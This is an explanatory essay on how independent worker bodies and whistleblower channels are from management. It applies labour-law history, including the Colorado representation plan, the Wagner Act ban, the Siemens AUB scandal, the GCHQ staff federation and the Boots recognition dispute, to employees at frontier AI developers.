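# Independence from Management: Worker Organisations and Whistleblower Channels at AI Developers

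## What independence from management means

Employees sometimes need to oppose their managers. They may want higher pay than managers wish to give, or know that a manager has broken the law or released something dangerous. Workers, employers and governments have created bodies and procedures for these situations, and their value depends heavily on whether managers can steer them or shut them down. Independence here means freedom from management's control and from the pressure managers could apply through money, appointments, rules or dismissal. Capture is the loss of that freedom, when a body meant to serve workers comes to serve management, the state or its own leaders' business interests.

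Independence from management has become a current issue at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from much older workplaces.

### Bargaining, consultation and reporting

A trade union is an organisation that workers form, join and pay for, mainly to negotiate pay, hours and conditions for a defined group of employees, called the bargaining unit. The employer first has to accept the union as the body it bargains with, a step called recognition. Some employers grant recognition freely, and others do so because the law compels them. A successful negotiation ends in a collective agreement, whose terms the employer cannot normally change alone. A union can also call a strike to put pressure on an employer that refuses its demands.

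Other representative bodies have closer ties to the employer. A staff association admits only one employer's staff, and that employer often helps to found it, sometimes with money. Some staff associations are little more than social clubs, while others negotiate pay and function as unions. A works council is a committee elected by the whole workforce, union members or not, to deal with management. Eurofound's *Employee representation*, a dictionary entry from the EU agency for working conditions, treats unions and works councils as the two main forms of workplace representation.

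A works council typically has a right to consultation, which a hotline lacks. EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, describes information as data that the employer gives employee representatives so that they can examine an issue, and consultation as dialogue and an exchange of views between the two sides. After consulting, an employer can still do what it had planned. Some councils have stronger rights, as in Germany, where the law adds co-determination, under which management needs the council's agreement on certain matters. According to Business Location Center's guide to that law, *German Works Council Constitution Act*, participation and co-determination cover "social, personnel and economic matters". Electing a council is optional, and employees may do so in any private company with at least five adult staff, three of whom have been there for more than six months.

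A whistleblower channel carries one person's knowledge to somebody who can investigate, possibly without giving that person's name. It has no members or elections and does not negotiate pay. Bargaining is poorly suited to carrying such reports because it deals with terms that many people share. Consultation has a more basic problem because it relies on data from the employer, and a whistleblower's information is often exactly what the employer left out.

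An internal channel takes reports to someone inside the company, such as a compliance team, while an external channel takes them to an outside body, such as a regulator or legislature. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions both a company's board and a designated government entity as possible recipients. A board oversees the managers but is still internal, and the chief executive usually sits on it.

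### Control, and exposure to control

If the chair of a staff committee takes instructions from the head of human resources, management controls the committee, and anyone who sees the emails will know. Another committee might have argued with management for ten years, won fairly often and never faced interference, yet still be vulnerable to control. The company can take back its office at a month's notice, and its secretary does the job in paid time that a manager grants week by week. The committee's good record is weak evidence of what would happen in a dispute serious enough for managers to use these powers. Its officers also know that managers have these powers, and may drop an awkward case without being asked.

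Evidence of actual control comes from conduct, such as an instruction or an abandoned case. An observer can detect vulnerability to control before anything has gone wrong by examining budgets, rules and contracts. Vulnerability is a matter of degree, because almost every workplace body depends on the employer for something.

The international rule on employer interference is Article 2 of the International Labour Organization's *Right to Organise and Collective Bargaining Convention* (Convention 98, 1949). The ILO is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all have votes. Article 2 requires that workers' and employers' organisations have adequate protection against interference by each other in their "establishment, functioning or administration". Interference includes acts designed to promote workers' organisations under an employer's domination, and support for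 such organisations, "by financial or other means", with the object of placing them under an employer's control.

Under this wording, whether an employer's support counts as interference depends largely on its "object". Lending a union a meeting room is interference if the employer does it to keep the union compliant, but not if the employer does it because meetings are useful. The distinction is sensible, since small unions often need this sort of help, but purpose is hard to prove, and the article's two examples do not obviously cover the committee with the revocable office. The British statutory definition of an independent union goes further, requiring freedom both from an employer's control and from exposure to interference that tends towards it.

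Convention 98 has two further limits here. First, it binds only the states that ratify it. UNHCR's *ILO Convention C098*, a table of ratifications from the UN refugee agency, lists Britain and Germany as parties but not the United States or China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. Second, Article 2 covers workers' organisations, not company hotlines, so it does not help an engineer decide whether to trust a hotline.

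### Six questions

The following questions work for a union, a works council or a hotline, and they look for vulnerability as well as control.

1. Who created the body, and who can abolish it?
2. Who pays for it?
3. Who chooses its officers or investigators?
4. Who decides what it may discuss?
5. Who can identify the people who use it, and punish them?
6. Where does a matter go if management refuses to act?

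At a hypothetical AI company, the legal department runs a hotline. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, oversees it and reports to the chief executive. An engineer uses the hotline to report that the chief executive ordered a model released before staff had finished the tests in the company's safety framework, its published rules for testing and limiting dangerous models.

A general counsel who sets up a hotline by memo can close it the same way. The ILO's *Convention C087*, on freedom of association, gives workers the right to found a union "without previous authorisation", write its rules and elect its representatives. A hotline required by statute would at least remain in place if executives changed their minds about it.

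The money for the hotline comes out of the legal department's budget, which the chief executive approves. Hiring an outside firm to take the calls helps less than one might hope. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, considered a similar arrangement, in which a developer hires an outside firm to check whether it follows its own framework. They warn that auditors may judge large clients too kindly because they want to keep them, and that small auditors could feel this pressure more because one client is a bigger share of their revenue. They also note that companies tend to want well-regarded auditors, which gives auditors a reason to stay honest. A hotline contractor also wants to keep its client, but it probably has less reputation at stake because few people outside the company ever see its work.

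The general counsel then assigns the investigation to a lawyer on her own team, so the person examining the chief executive's conduct works for someone the chief executive can dismiss. The same lawyer might handle a complaint about a warehouse supervisor's expenses perfectly well. Most complaints are probably more like that one, so a hotline can have an excellent record and still fail on the complaint that matters most.

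If the hotline's terms, which the legal department wrote, cover only breaches of law, the lawyer can close the file as out of scope without examining the facts. The chief executive's decision then goes unreviewed, even though nobody has lied or hidden anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes the same gap in whistleblower law. Many existing protections centre on violations of the law, but releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be clearly risky without being illegal anywhere.

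The engineer left her name off the form, but she might still be identified, because she filled it in on a company laptop and perhaps five people knew that the tests were unfinished. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly selected 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They found retaliation in 17 to 20 of the cases (the range reflects missing information), including at least six unjust dismissals. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. These rates may not hold for ordinary complaints, because the cases are famous and anonymous whistleblowers in particular seldom become famous.

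This company has no channel beyond the hotline, so she cannot take her complaint any further inside it once the file is closed. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 whistleblowers, half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 25 made their last one outside it. The sample's focus on notable whistleblowers distorts this figure too, since a complaint that a company quietly puts right rarely becomes well known. But Beri and Baker note that earlier research without this bias also found that whistleblowers moved from internal to external reporting. At least 12 of the 30 had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported.

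A company can fix some of these problems by sending complaints about executives straight to a board member who has no job at the company and can hire an outside investigator. Executives would then no longer control who investigates them, but the chief executive would still approve the budget and might still guess the engineer's name. Such partial independence is normal. German employees decide whether to have a works council and elect its members, which gives the council strong independence in how it is formed and who sits on it. But the law requires the council to cooperate with the employer in good faith, a duty that a union does not have merely because it exists.

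The six questions are also not equally important. A safe way to report outside the company makes up for a lot, because an engineer who can go to a regulator does not have to rely on the hotline being run honestly. If she has no such option, a hotline that management controls can be worse than no hotline, because by using it she alerts the people she is complaining about that someone has complained. But few people will report outside the company if it means losing their job, so a good answer to the question about refusals is worth little without a good answer to the question about punishment.

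### Why it matters at AI developers

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and risks, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They asked for an anonymous channel for raising concerns with company boards, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise, and accepted that once an adequate channel existed, staff should use it first. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all those who then worked at OpenAI.

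Knowledge is also unevenly shared within a company. According to Homewood and colleagues, the people who apply a safety framework know things that nearly everyone else does not, including senior managers, the board and employees on other projects. A report from one of those few people may therefore be news even to directors who would want to act on it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for whistleblowing in AI partly from its record in cases of other corporate wrongdoing, where outsiders also lacked information. It adds that trade secrecy and copyright can block other forms of disclosure.

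The same staff are easy to put under pressure. Many work in the United States, where employment is at will by default. Either side can end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid, and the employer need not say what the reason was. If a company fires an engineer a month after she complains, she usually has to show that the complaint was the cause. If she complained about a danger that no law yet covered, she may have no claim even if she can show this.

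Many employees at AI developers receive much of their pay in shares, which a company can withhold after they leave. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign an exit agreement.

Owning shares can also keep employees quiet, even when no manager threatens them. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which employees were dishonest as a group when they stood to gain collectively, and suggest that a model's release, or a rise in the company's market value, could be such a reward. None of the six questions would reveal this incentive. Even if a union at an AI developer had its own money, elected its own officers and could contact the regulator directly, its members might prefer not to delay a launch that their savings depend on.

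## Worker bodies founded or funded by employers: American representation plans and the Siemens AUB

### The Colorado plan

In 1913 coal miners in Colorado went on strike against several companies, the largest of which was the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company. They made demands about wages and hours, but above all wanted the companies to recognise their union, the United Mine Workers. The companies refused, and strikers who had lost their company houses moved into tents with their families. On 20 April 1914, during a battle in the tent colony at Ludlow, eleven children and two women suffocated.

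The company responded with a representation plan, which became a model for American company unions, the worker organisations that an employer creates, funds or controls. Selekman and Van Kleeck traced the plan's history in *Employes' Representation in Coal Mines* (1924), using letters, testimony and interviews with miners and managers in the camps. In August 1914 John D. Rockefeller Jr, the company's largest shareholder, asked William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to outline an organisation that would give miners collective bargaining and the other advantages of a union. King suggested joint boards of managers and employees. The company's executives disliked the timing, because creating a board during the strike would look like an admission that the miners had needed one. The company's president, Jesse Welborn, also doubted that miners should choose their own representatives,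 and wrote that at some mines the manager could pick three men who would "in every sense of the word be safe".

The strike collapsed in December 1914. King then drafted the plan with company officials and Rockefeller. In October 1915 the miners approved it by 2,404 votes to 442, in a ballot that did not include the option of recognising the union.

Under the plan, employees at each mine elected at least two representatives a year by secret ballot, and larger mines had one for every 150 employees. Only employees could stand. Representatives sat with an equal number of managers on joint committees on safety, on health and housing, on recreation and education, and on industrial disputes. They could raise nearly anything about work or life in the camps. A miner with a grievance could appeal up the hierarchy to the company's president, then to a joint committee, and finally to arbitrators or the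 state's industrial commission.

The plan's written terms allowed an outsider to make the final decision, but according to Selekman and Van Kleeck, representatives mostly carried complaints to officials, who decided them. The company paid all the plan's expenses, but it made up a representative's lost wages only for duties it had assigned. A representative who looked into a complaint on his own initiative did so at his own expense and might annoy his employer.

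Miners seem to have understood this. In the 1921 elections 1,681 of 3,622 eligible employees voted, and officials had to work to get even that many. In two camps they had the ballot boxes carried through the mine. Some of the winners were "fire bosses", minor supervisors who hoped to become foremen. Miners said they could no more bring a grievance to a fire boss than to a company official. At one point employees proposed a full-time general representative whom they would pay themselves. The company agreed, but the miners voted the idea down, partly because a senior manager had campaigned for it and partly because they doubted that a fellow worker in the post could achieve much.

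The plan had least effect on pay. The company generally followed its competitors' wage scale, whose increases had been won by the United Mine Workers, the union it refused to recognise. In 1921, the one time it departed from that scale, it cut wages by 30 per cent. As evidence that the men consented, it cited a petition for lower wages that had gone round the mines for them to sign individually. The men struck, but the company restored the old scale only after the national strike of 1922.

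Selekman and Van Kleeck also found improvements since 1915. Workers no longer had to buy from company stores, schooling was better, and life in the camps was healthier and happier. They credited these changes mainly to management's initiative, and management can grant improvements for years without giving workers the power to insist on more.

### How far the plans spread

Rockefeller promoted the plan to other companies. The First World War also helped it spread, because federal agencies wanted uninterrupted production and encouraged shop committees. *Worker Voice* (Patmore, 2016), a history of workplace representation between the wars, gives these figures from the National Industrial Conference Board, a business research body.

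| Year | Companies with plans | Employees covered |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1919 | 145 | 403,765 |
| 1922 | 385 | 690,000 |
| 1924 | 421 | 1,240,704 |
| 1926 | 432 | 1,369,078 |
| 1928 | 399 | 1,547,766 |
| 1932 | 313 | 1,263,194 |

The plans covered about 10 per cent as many workers as belonged to unions in 1919, and 45 per cent as many by 1928. The Depression then cut many plans' budgets, and some became largely inactive.

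The plans recovered because of the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which was meant to help workers organise. It recognised a right to bargain through freely chosen representatives, and employers hurried to supply representatives before unions could. US Steel set up plans in all its mills and mines that June without involving workers in the design. Patmore puts coverage at 1.8 million workers in 1934 and 2.5 million in 1935, but also quotes the historian David Brody's estimate of about three million for 1934, more than the unions had. On either estimate, the plans had become a serious rival to unions.

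The timing of many plans is good evidence that employers introduced them to keep unions out. Midvale Steel, for example, introduced one after a machinists' union began recruiting its workers in April 1918. The next year a convention of 93 Midvale representatives condemned workers' demands for higher wages and shorter hours as "uneconomic and unwise".

### The American ban

Congress banned most such plans in the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, often called the Wagner Act. The ban depends on what are now sections 2(5) and 8(a)(2).

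Section 2(5) counts any body as a labour organisation if employees take part in it and it exists at least partly for "dealing with employers" about grievances, labour disputes, pay, hours or conditions of work. Even a loose committee with no members, dues or constitution can qualify. Section 8(a)(2) forbids an employer to "dominate or interfere with the formation or administration" of such an organisation or to give it financial or other support. An employer may still let employees confer with it during paid time. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, can order a company to stop dealing with a dominated body and disband it.

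The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that an employer's good intentions do not excuse its control over a worker body. Newport News Shipbuilding had run a representation committee since 1927 and had revised it after the Act passed. Although the workers seemed content with the committee and the shipyard had avoided serious disputes, the Court upheld the Board's order to disband it, because the company had shaped its structure and kept a say over changes to it. American law is stricter on this point than the ILO convention, under which the employer's purpose matters. It is also stricter than British law, under which such a body may exist but can be denied certification as independent.

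In Cabot Carbon (1959), the Supreme Court widened the ban's reach. The company's employee committees made proposals on matters such as seniority and holidays, and management decided on them. The company argued that the committees were not labour organisations because they did not bargain. The Court held that "dealing with" an employer is broader than bargaining and includes making proposals and requests.

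By the 1980s many companies were setting up employee teams to improve quality and morale, and it was unclear which of them this rule covered. Electromation, a small Indiana manufacturer, set up five "action committees" after employees complained about changes to their terms of employment. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Electromation, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, each committee had five employees, a manager or supervisor, and the benefits manager, who set the agenda. The company paid employees for their time and supplied the room. One committee drew up an attendance bonus, which management rejected as too expensive. In December 1992 the Board found that the committees were labour organisations and that Electromation had dominated them. A federal appeals court enforced the Board's order in 1994.

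A company can stay within the law by giving a committee real authority, because a committee that makes management's decisions itself is not dealing with management. Crown Cork and Seal ran a can factory in Texas with about 150 employees, all of whom belonged to production teams. According to Boggs's *Crown, Cork & Seal Co*, the teams decided questions of production, quality, training, attendance, safety, maintenance and discipline. In 2001 the Board held that seven committees at the plant did not exist to deal with the employer. Whiteford's *NLRB Approves Employer's Use of Employee Committees* (2001), a law firm's note, explains that they were acting with a supervisor's authority.

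The law is therefore more likely to prohibit a committee that can only make recommendations than one that can make decisions. NCEO (2001), an organisation that promotes employee ownership, considered teams that could only make recommendations legally safe too. That view is hard to reconcile with Cabot Carbon if the recommendations come from the group and concern working conditions, and management regularly accepts or rejects them.

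### Two staff councils at an AI company

Suppose an American AI company sets up a staff council to discuss pay and workload. Company lawyers write its charter, and each research group elects a member. Every month the council sends proposals to the head of human resources, who accepts some and rejects others.

The council is a labour organisation under the statute. Employees take part in it, its subjects include pay and conditions of work such as workload, and it makes proposals that management accepts or rejects, which counts as "dealing" under Cabot Carbon. The company wrote the council's charter and controls its structure, so it has very probably broken section 8(a)(2). The elections would not change that, nor would a survey in which every employee praised the council. If somebody filed a charge, the Board could order the company to dissolve the council.

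The company could follow Crown Cork and let the council make some decisions itself, perhaps about the rota for night cover. It is unlikely to give the council control of the salary budget. Employees who want to argue about pay through their own body would have to found and fund it themselves, as members of the Alphabet Workers Union have at Google's parent company.

A council confined to model safety would review test results, ask whether a release complies with the company's safety framework, and advise the chief executive. These are questions about a product, so section 2(5) probably does not cover them. Even *Employer Dominated Labor Organizations*, a paper from the machinists' union (IAM) that defends the ban, accepts that employers may set up committees on quality, efficiency and productivity by themselves. Model safety looks closer to quality than to pay.

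If so, the company may choose every member, write every agenda and close the council just before a disputed launch without violating the ban. The council is lawful because the Act does not regulate it, so staff cannot tell from its legality whether it is independent.

The boundary would also be hard to enforce. A tester might complain to the council that her manager took her off a project for reporting a bad result, which is a grievance. Another might say that the team cannot test properly on 80-hour weeks, and hours are on the statute's list. If the council regularly took such matters to management, it could become an unlawful labour organisation, so a cautious company lawyer would tell it to discuss only the models. A rule against employer control would then give a safety council a reason to avoid complaints about retaliation, which are among those it most needs to hear.

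### Whether the ban was a mistake

One can argue for repeal while accepting that companies used the plans against unions. Kaufman (2000), in *The Case for the Company Union*, accepts that labour historians' main criticisms have some truth, and sometimes a lot: that companies created the plans to avoid unions, that management ran them, that they did little to improve pay, and that they held back the union movement. But he concludes that the plans benefited workers on balance and that Congress made a mistake in 1935.

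Kaufman's argument starts from conditions before the plans, when the foreman in many American factories hired, promoted and fired as he saw fit, and often set piece rates too. Kaufman sees the better plans of the 1920s as part of the first serious attempts at personnel management, giving workers a way to bypass the foreman. The economist David Fairris likewise called the company unions of that decade a definite improvement for workers as well as firms, and the historian Daniel Nelson thought that several of them served both sides.

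Colorado provides some support for this. The company limited its superintendents' power to dismiss people, and one of its officials told Selekman and Van Kleeck that miners' suggestions had helped make the mines safer, though he had an interest in saying so. *The Employee Representation Plan*, a university history page, also finds signs, in transcripts of meetings with representatives, that Rockefeller and his managers took the plan seriously.

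The historian Sanford Jacoby, one of the critics Kaufman quotes, writes that workers feared reprisals from supervisors and so tended to limit their grievances to safety and other physical conditions. On this view, the plans improved safety partly because it was one of the few subjects a representative could raise without much personal risk. Even on safety, Selekman and Van Kleeck found complaints that representatives knew about and had not pursued.

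Much of the disagreement about the plans depends on what they are compared with. A joint committee was an improvement on a foreman who could sack anyone, and Kaufman is right that many historians give it too little credit. But the plans look much worse next to a union, which was the relevant comparison for many Colorado miners. When the United Mine Workers called a national strike in 1919, on average 62 per cent of the company's miners stayed away from work.

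The dispute today is about whether the ban stops useful cooperation. In 1996 Congress passed a bill to relax the ban, but President Clinton vetoed it. The machinists' union argues that tens of thousands of lawful cooperation programmes already exist. That is an advocate's figure, but the ban does leave room for cooperation. Employers can consult staff about production as much as they like and talk to individual employees about anything. The ban stops them from designing the body that represents employees on pay and conditions.

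### Representatives who changed sides

Some of these bodies came to act independently of the employers that founded them. Patmore reports that under the US Steel plans of 1933, the first representatives at the Duquesne mill tended to be highly paid men with close ties to management, and no Black worker ever served. But the plans held real elections and gave representatives some practice in confronting managers. By 1936, some of those representatives were meeting their counterparts from other mills and demanding higher pay.

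That June the Steel Workers Organizing Committee, a new union drive with money from the United Mine Workers, began recruiting in the industry. Its organisers tried to win over the plan representatives, who already had offices, voters and a reason to speak to everybody in the mill, and many joined. When US Steel offered a pay rise linked to the cost of living in November, several representatives refused to sign the agreement. In March 1937 the company recognised the Organizing Committee as bargaining agent for its members.

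The Supreme Court did not uphold the Wagner Act until the following month, so the ban cannot fully explain the outcome. The representatives had won their seats in elections that management did not fully control, and they could now turn to an outside union for money, advice and allies at other mills. Colorado representatives could get none of these through their plan, and elections without that support had left it much as the company wanted.

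According to Jacoby, few company unions survived into the 1940s, because they either joined national unions or the Labor Board disbanded them. Multinational Monitor (1993) describes a similar case at Electromation, where a judge ordered the company to disband its committees and the Board's regional office to hold a new union election. The Teamsters won the election and had a contract a few months later.

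### Siemens and the AUB

Siemens's German employees already elected works councils with legal rights, so the company did not need to create a worker body. Candidates usually stand on lists, and the strongest lists at Siemens came from IG Metall, the metalworkers' union. Siemens secretly funded a rival, the AUB, which presented itself as an association of independent employees and won council seats.

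Siemens funded the AUB through Wilhelm Schelsky, a former Siemens employee who led the AUB and also ran a consultancy. Johannes Feldmayer, a Siemens executive who later joined the company's central board, signed an agreement with him in 2001. Schelsky's firm then billed Siemens for consulting and training, but the real purpose of the payments was to build up the AUB as a counterweight to IG Metall. The payments came to about €30 million between 2001 and 2006 and covered staff, offices and campaigns on a scale that the AUB could hardly have afforded from its members' dues.

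The scheme was uncovered by tax investigators, not by an election officer or works council. The authorities arrested Schelsky and then Feldmayer in early 2007. In November 2008 a court in Nuremberg sentenced Schelsky to four and a half years in prison for offences including tax evasion, and gave Feldmayer a suspended two-year sentence and a fine.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reviewed the case in 2010 and held that an employer unlawfully influences a works council election if its money lets one list campaign more effectively than it otherwise could and its role is hidden. But the court rejected the lower court's view that breaking this rule was in itself a criminal breach of trust towards Siemens, reasoning that the rule protects employees' free choice, not the company's assets.

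The offence was that Siemens secretly funded one side in works council elections. German law requires employers to pay the necessary costs of their works councils, whichever list wins, so company funding was not an offence in itself.

The secret ballot gave no protection against this. It kept managers from finding out how an engineer voted, but she could still be unaware of who had paid for a candidate's leaflets. She could freely vote for him because she mistakenly believed he was independent of the company as well as the union. Even the candidate might not have known where the money came from. The next election would not necessarily correct the mistake, because the AUB could use the same money to train its councillors and help them with casework, giving voters good reasons to re-elect them.

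Unlike employees at Siemens, Colorado's miners knew that the company paid for their representatives, and many trusted the plan less as a result. At Siemens the works council's budget would have looked normal, and an employee could have discovered the company's funding only by seeing the accounts of the candidates for election to the council.

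## The British test of union independence: GCHQ and Boots

In Britain an employer may found and fund a worker body, but a public official called the Certification Officer can refuse to certify it as independent. A union applying for a certificate has to show the officer where its money comes from. Siemens employees had no way to find this out about the AUB. Under the Certification Officer's 2024 guidance, *Apply for a Certificate of Independence*, the union pays £997, objectors have a month to come forward, and the officer can withdraw a certificate if the union later loses its independence. The certificate matters mainly because only independent unions can use the statutory procedure that compels an employer to bargain.

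### The legal test

Section 5 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* sets two conditions for a union's independence. An employer, or a group or association of employers, must not dominate or control the union. The union must also not be "liable to interference" from them that tends towards such control, whether through financial or material support "or by any other means whatsoever". Because a union must meet both conditions, the Certification Officer can refuse a certificate for liability to interference without deciding whether the employer controls the union.

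"Liable" to interference could mean likely to suffer it or only exposed to it. The Certification Officer's *Certificate of Independence* (2001), a decision refusing a certificate, reports that the Court of Appeal chose the second meaning in 1979, in a case that left the staff association at Squibb UK without a certificate. Lord Denning said that one should imagine a future disagreement between employer and association, even a "completely unlikely" one, and ask what pressure the employer could apply and what facilities it could withdraw. The officer therefore needs no evidence that an employer has ever interfered. The hypothetical committee described earlier would probably fail despite its good record, because its office is revocable.

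The method for judging exposure comes from a 1977 case about the cement company Blue Circle, which wanted its in-house staff association to count as independent just as new recognition procedures came in. The Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from the officer's decisions, approved the practice of weighing a union's circumstances under several headings. There are now six: history, membership base, organisation and structure, finance, employer-provided facilities, and negotiating record. The tribunal also said that an association created by management had "a heavy onus" to show that it had shaken off "paternal control", and expected this to take a long time.

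The 2001 refusal, which shows how the headings apply in practice, concerned NISA, the staff association at the newspaper publisher News International. The company set up NISA's earliest predecessor in 1988 and appointed all its members. Elections came in gradually, and the association had become a union by 2000, but the company's human resources staff still organised and attended its executive's meetings until early 2001.

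Every employee belonged to NISA automatically and paid nothing. NISA had no membership list, so it relied on the company to send out its mailings, and the company could have refused to send any it disliked. The company funded NISA through a £250,000 trust fund, and the balance would go back to the company if NISA merged with another union. The Certification Officer called this a "gift with strings". One member of NISA's executive suggested that they could ask the company for more if the money ran out.

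NISA's strongest evidence was its negotiating record. Its predecessors had obtained bonuses and a three-year pay award, which even the objecting unions agreed were good for staff. But the officer could not tell whether they had won these or had been pushing at "the open door of a compliant employer". NISA also cited surveys in which staff preferred it to traditional unions. He considered the surveys irrelevant, since employees might well favour an organisation that was free to join and had management's backing.

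He was right to be wary of the pay deals, because an employer that wants its association to win a certificate has a reason to be generous before the decision. But the criteria are hard for a new association to meet. Few begin with subscriptions, a membership list and an office of their own, and one that accepts the employer's help to get them may spend years proving that it no longer needs that help.

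### GCHQ's staff federation

GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the British agency that intercepts communications for intelligence, is the closest precedent for a workforce that wants representation while handling state secrets. Its staff could belong to national unions until the government banned membership in 1984. Ministers were responding to strikes and other industrial action between 1979 and 1981. According to the judgment in *Council of Civil Service Unions v Minister for the Civil Service*, the unions' legal challenge to the ban, a union official had said in 1979 that a strike would "completely paralyse Government communications".

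Staff could still join a departmental association approved by GCHQ's director, which became the Government Communications Staff Federation. The Certification Officer refused it a certificate of independence in 1989, and the appeal tribunal upheld the refusal in 1992. Both thought the federation could not be independent because nobody at GCHQ could remain a member if the director withdrew his approval.

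The government dropped the approval requirement in December 1995, and the federation applied again the next month. About 45 per cent of GCHQ's staff belonged to it, its finances looked healthy, and it had a record of determined negotiation. Nobody formally objected, and management wanted it to be independent. The Certification Officer nevertheless refused again in *Certificate of Independence*, dated 6 November 1996.

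His main objection was to a new condition of employment, which allowed GCHQ staff to belong only to a union whose officers were GCHQ employees and answered only to their fellow employees. The federation's officers therefore negotiated with the same managers who decided their own pay, promotion and postings. The federation replied that GCHQ did not move people against their will. Management did not confirm this, but said that the federation's elected officers could not be moved because they were on special paid leave. The Certification Officer answered that paid leave was a privilege that a hostile management could withdraw.

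The same condition stopped the federation from merging with another union or recruiting voting members elsewhere. If the federation had broken it, every member at GCHQ would have had to leave the federation. Most unions that break an agreement with an employer risk losing recognition but keep their members.

The federation also depended on GCHQ for offices and for £76,000 a year in salaries. It argued that it could rent rooms for £5,200 a year, hire clerical help for less than £20,000 and have its officers work in their own time. The Certification Officer accepted that it could survive this way, but it would have needed over 80 per cent more in subscriptions to keep up its existing service. Without that money, its two full-time officers would have had to run it on top of their ordinary jobs. The Certification Officer noted that other unions had reduced their dependence on the employer by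 reimbursing it in full.

The federation also had few ways to fight back. GCHQ banned strikes and disciplined anyone who encouraged them. Other independent unions had given up striking, but they could change their minds, as the Royal College of Nursing had. If managers denied a federation officer promotion because of her union work, she could not take them to an industrial tribunal, the court for employment disputes, unless she could argue that they had in effect dismissed her. The Foreign Secretary assured the Certification Officer that he had never envisaged such treatment. The Certification Officer believed him, but held that the assurance showed only that interference was unlikely.

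He wrote that either the rule on who could hold office or the dependence on GCHQ's facilities would almost always be enough to deny a certificate to a single-employer union. In each case the risk was not "trivial or fanciful or illusory", the test set by Lord Justice Shaw, another Squibb judge. He accepted that some of the restrictions might stem from national security, but he had no power to make exceptions for it. He also declined to base his decision on the chance of another ban like the one in 1984, because then no union confined to GCHQ could ever qualify, and he believed that one could.

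GCHQ's staff got an independent union in 1997, when a new Labour government lifted the ban and national unions returned. The certificate procedure had not given them one.

An AI developer that does classified work, or worries about the theft of its models, might also want only its own employees to represent staff. Under the GCHQ reasoning, such a rule would weaken independence even if the security motive were sincere, because management would still control the representatives' careers. Limiting what representatives may see or disclose would probably do less harm, since staff could still elect an outsider with the right clearance.

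### How Boots blocked a union

In the dispute at Boots, a pharmacy chain, the Certification Officer found that a staff association was not independent, but Boots was still able to use the association to keep out an independent union.

The association was the Boots Pharmacists Association (BPA), which dated from the 1970s. Its members paid subscriptions, and its elected chief executive did not work for Boots. Boots met the BPA five times a year for consultation but had never negotiated pay with it. Its rival, the Pharmacists' Defence Association Union (PDAU), had held a certificate of independence since 2010. The PDAU claimed 2,100 members among some 5,500 Boots pharmacists, though Boots put the total at 6,800.

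The PDAU formally requested recognition in January 2012. After Boots refused, the union applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition disputes. Boots then offered talks, and the union put its application on hold. According to the committee's *Paragraph 35 Decision* (2013), Boots signed a recognition agreement with the BPA on 1 March. It met the PDAU the next day without mentioning the agreement, which it revealed only later that month. The committee found that Boots had "deliberately misled the Union in order to buy time".

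The agreement gave the BPA bargaining rights on two subjects, facilities for its own officials and the machinery for consultation. Boots chose them because of paragraph 35 of the statutory recognition procedure, which prevents the committee from accepting a union's application if the employer already recognises a union to bargain for any of the same workers. The recognised union need not be independent, and the bargaining need not cover pay. Bogg and Dukes point out in *Article 11 ECHR and the Right to Collective Bargaining* that the labour lawyer Keith Ewing warned in 2000 that the rule gave employers a reason to recognise a dependent union before an independent one could apply.

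The committee accepted the PDAU's second application anyway, in January 2013. It interpreted paragraph 35 in the light of Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to form and join unions. It concluded that an agreement without bargaining on pay, hours and holidays did not block the application. Boots challenged the decision in the High Court, where Sir Brian Keith ruled a year later that the paragraph's wording did not allow this interpretation, though he thought the result breached Article 11.

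After the government intervened in *Boots Management Services Ltd v The Central Arbitration Committee* (2014), the High Court judge changed his mind about the breach. He reasoned that any pharmacist at Boots could apply to end the BPA's recognition, and that if this succeeded, the PDAU could apply again. The Court of Appeal agreed in February 2017. It held that Article 11 does not entitle every union to recognition in all circumstances, and that states have wide discretion in designing their procedures.

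This reasoning relied on a pharmacist being willing to challenge an arrangement that her employer wanted to keep. Keith accepted that an unscrupulous employer might deny such a person promotion or pick her for redundancy, although nobody had suggested that Boots would. But the law offered compensation, and he considered the worry "more theoretical than real". He thought that if the PDAU could not find one willing pharmacist, it probably lacked the support to win recognition anyway.

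Bogg and Dukes object that the Court of Appeal endorsed this view without citing any research on how the procedure works in practice. They also describe the procedure as weighted against removal, because the BPA had a legal right of access to the voters and Boots could speak to them freely, while the PDAU had no right of access. Keith's inference about support is also weak, because a pharmacist can want a union and vote for it in a secret ballot, yet not want to put her name to the application.

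### The ballots

Six pharmacists applied to have the union de-recognised in July 2017, and their names appear at the top of the Central Arbitration Committee's *Declaration that the Union is to be De-recognised* (2018). The committee accepted their application that November. Negotiations followed, and then a dispute over who could vote.

The postal ballot opened on 10 May 2018. The applicants complained that Boots's list of names and addresses contained many errors, and the committee extended the deadline to 1 June. Of 6,890 eligible workers, 3,308 returned papers, 46 of them spoilt. Workers voted 2,826 to 436 to end the BPA's recognition.

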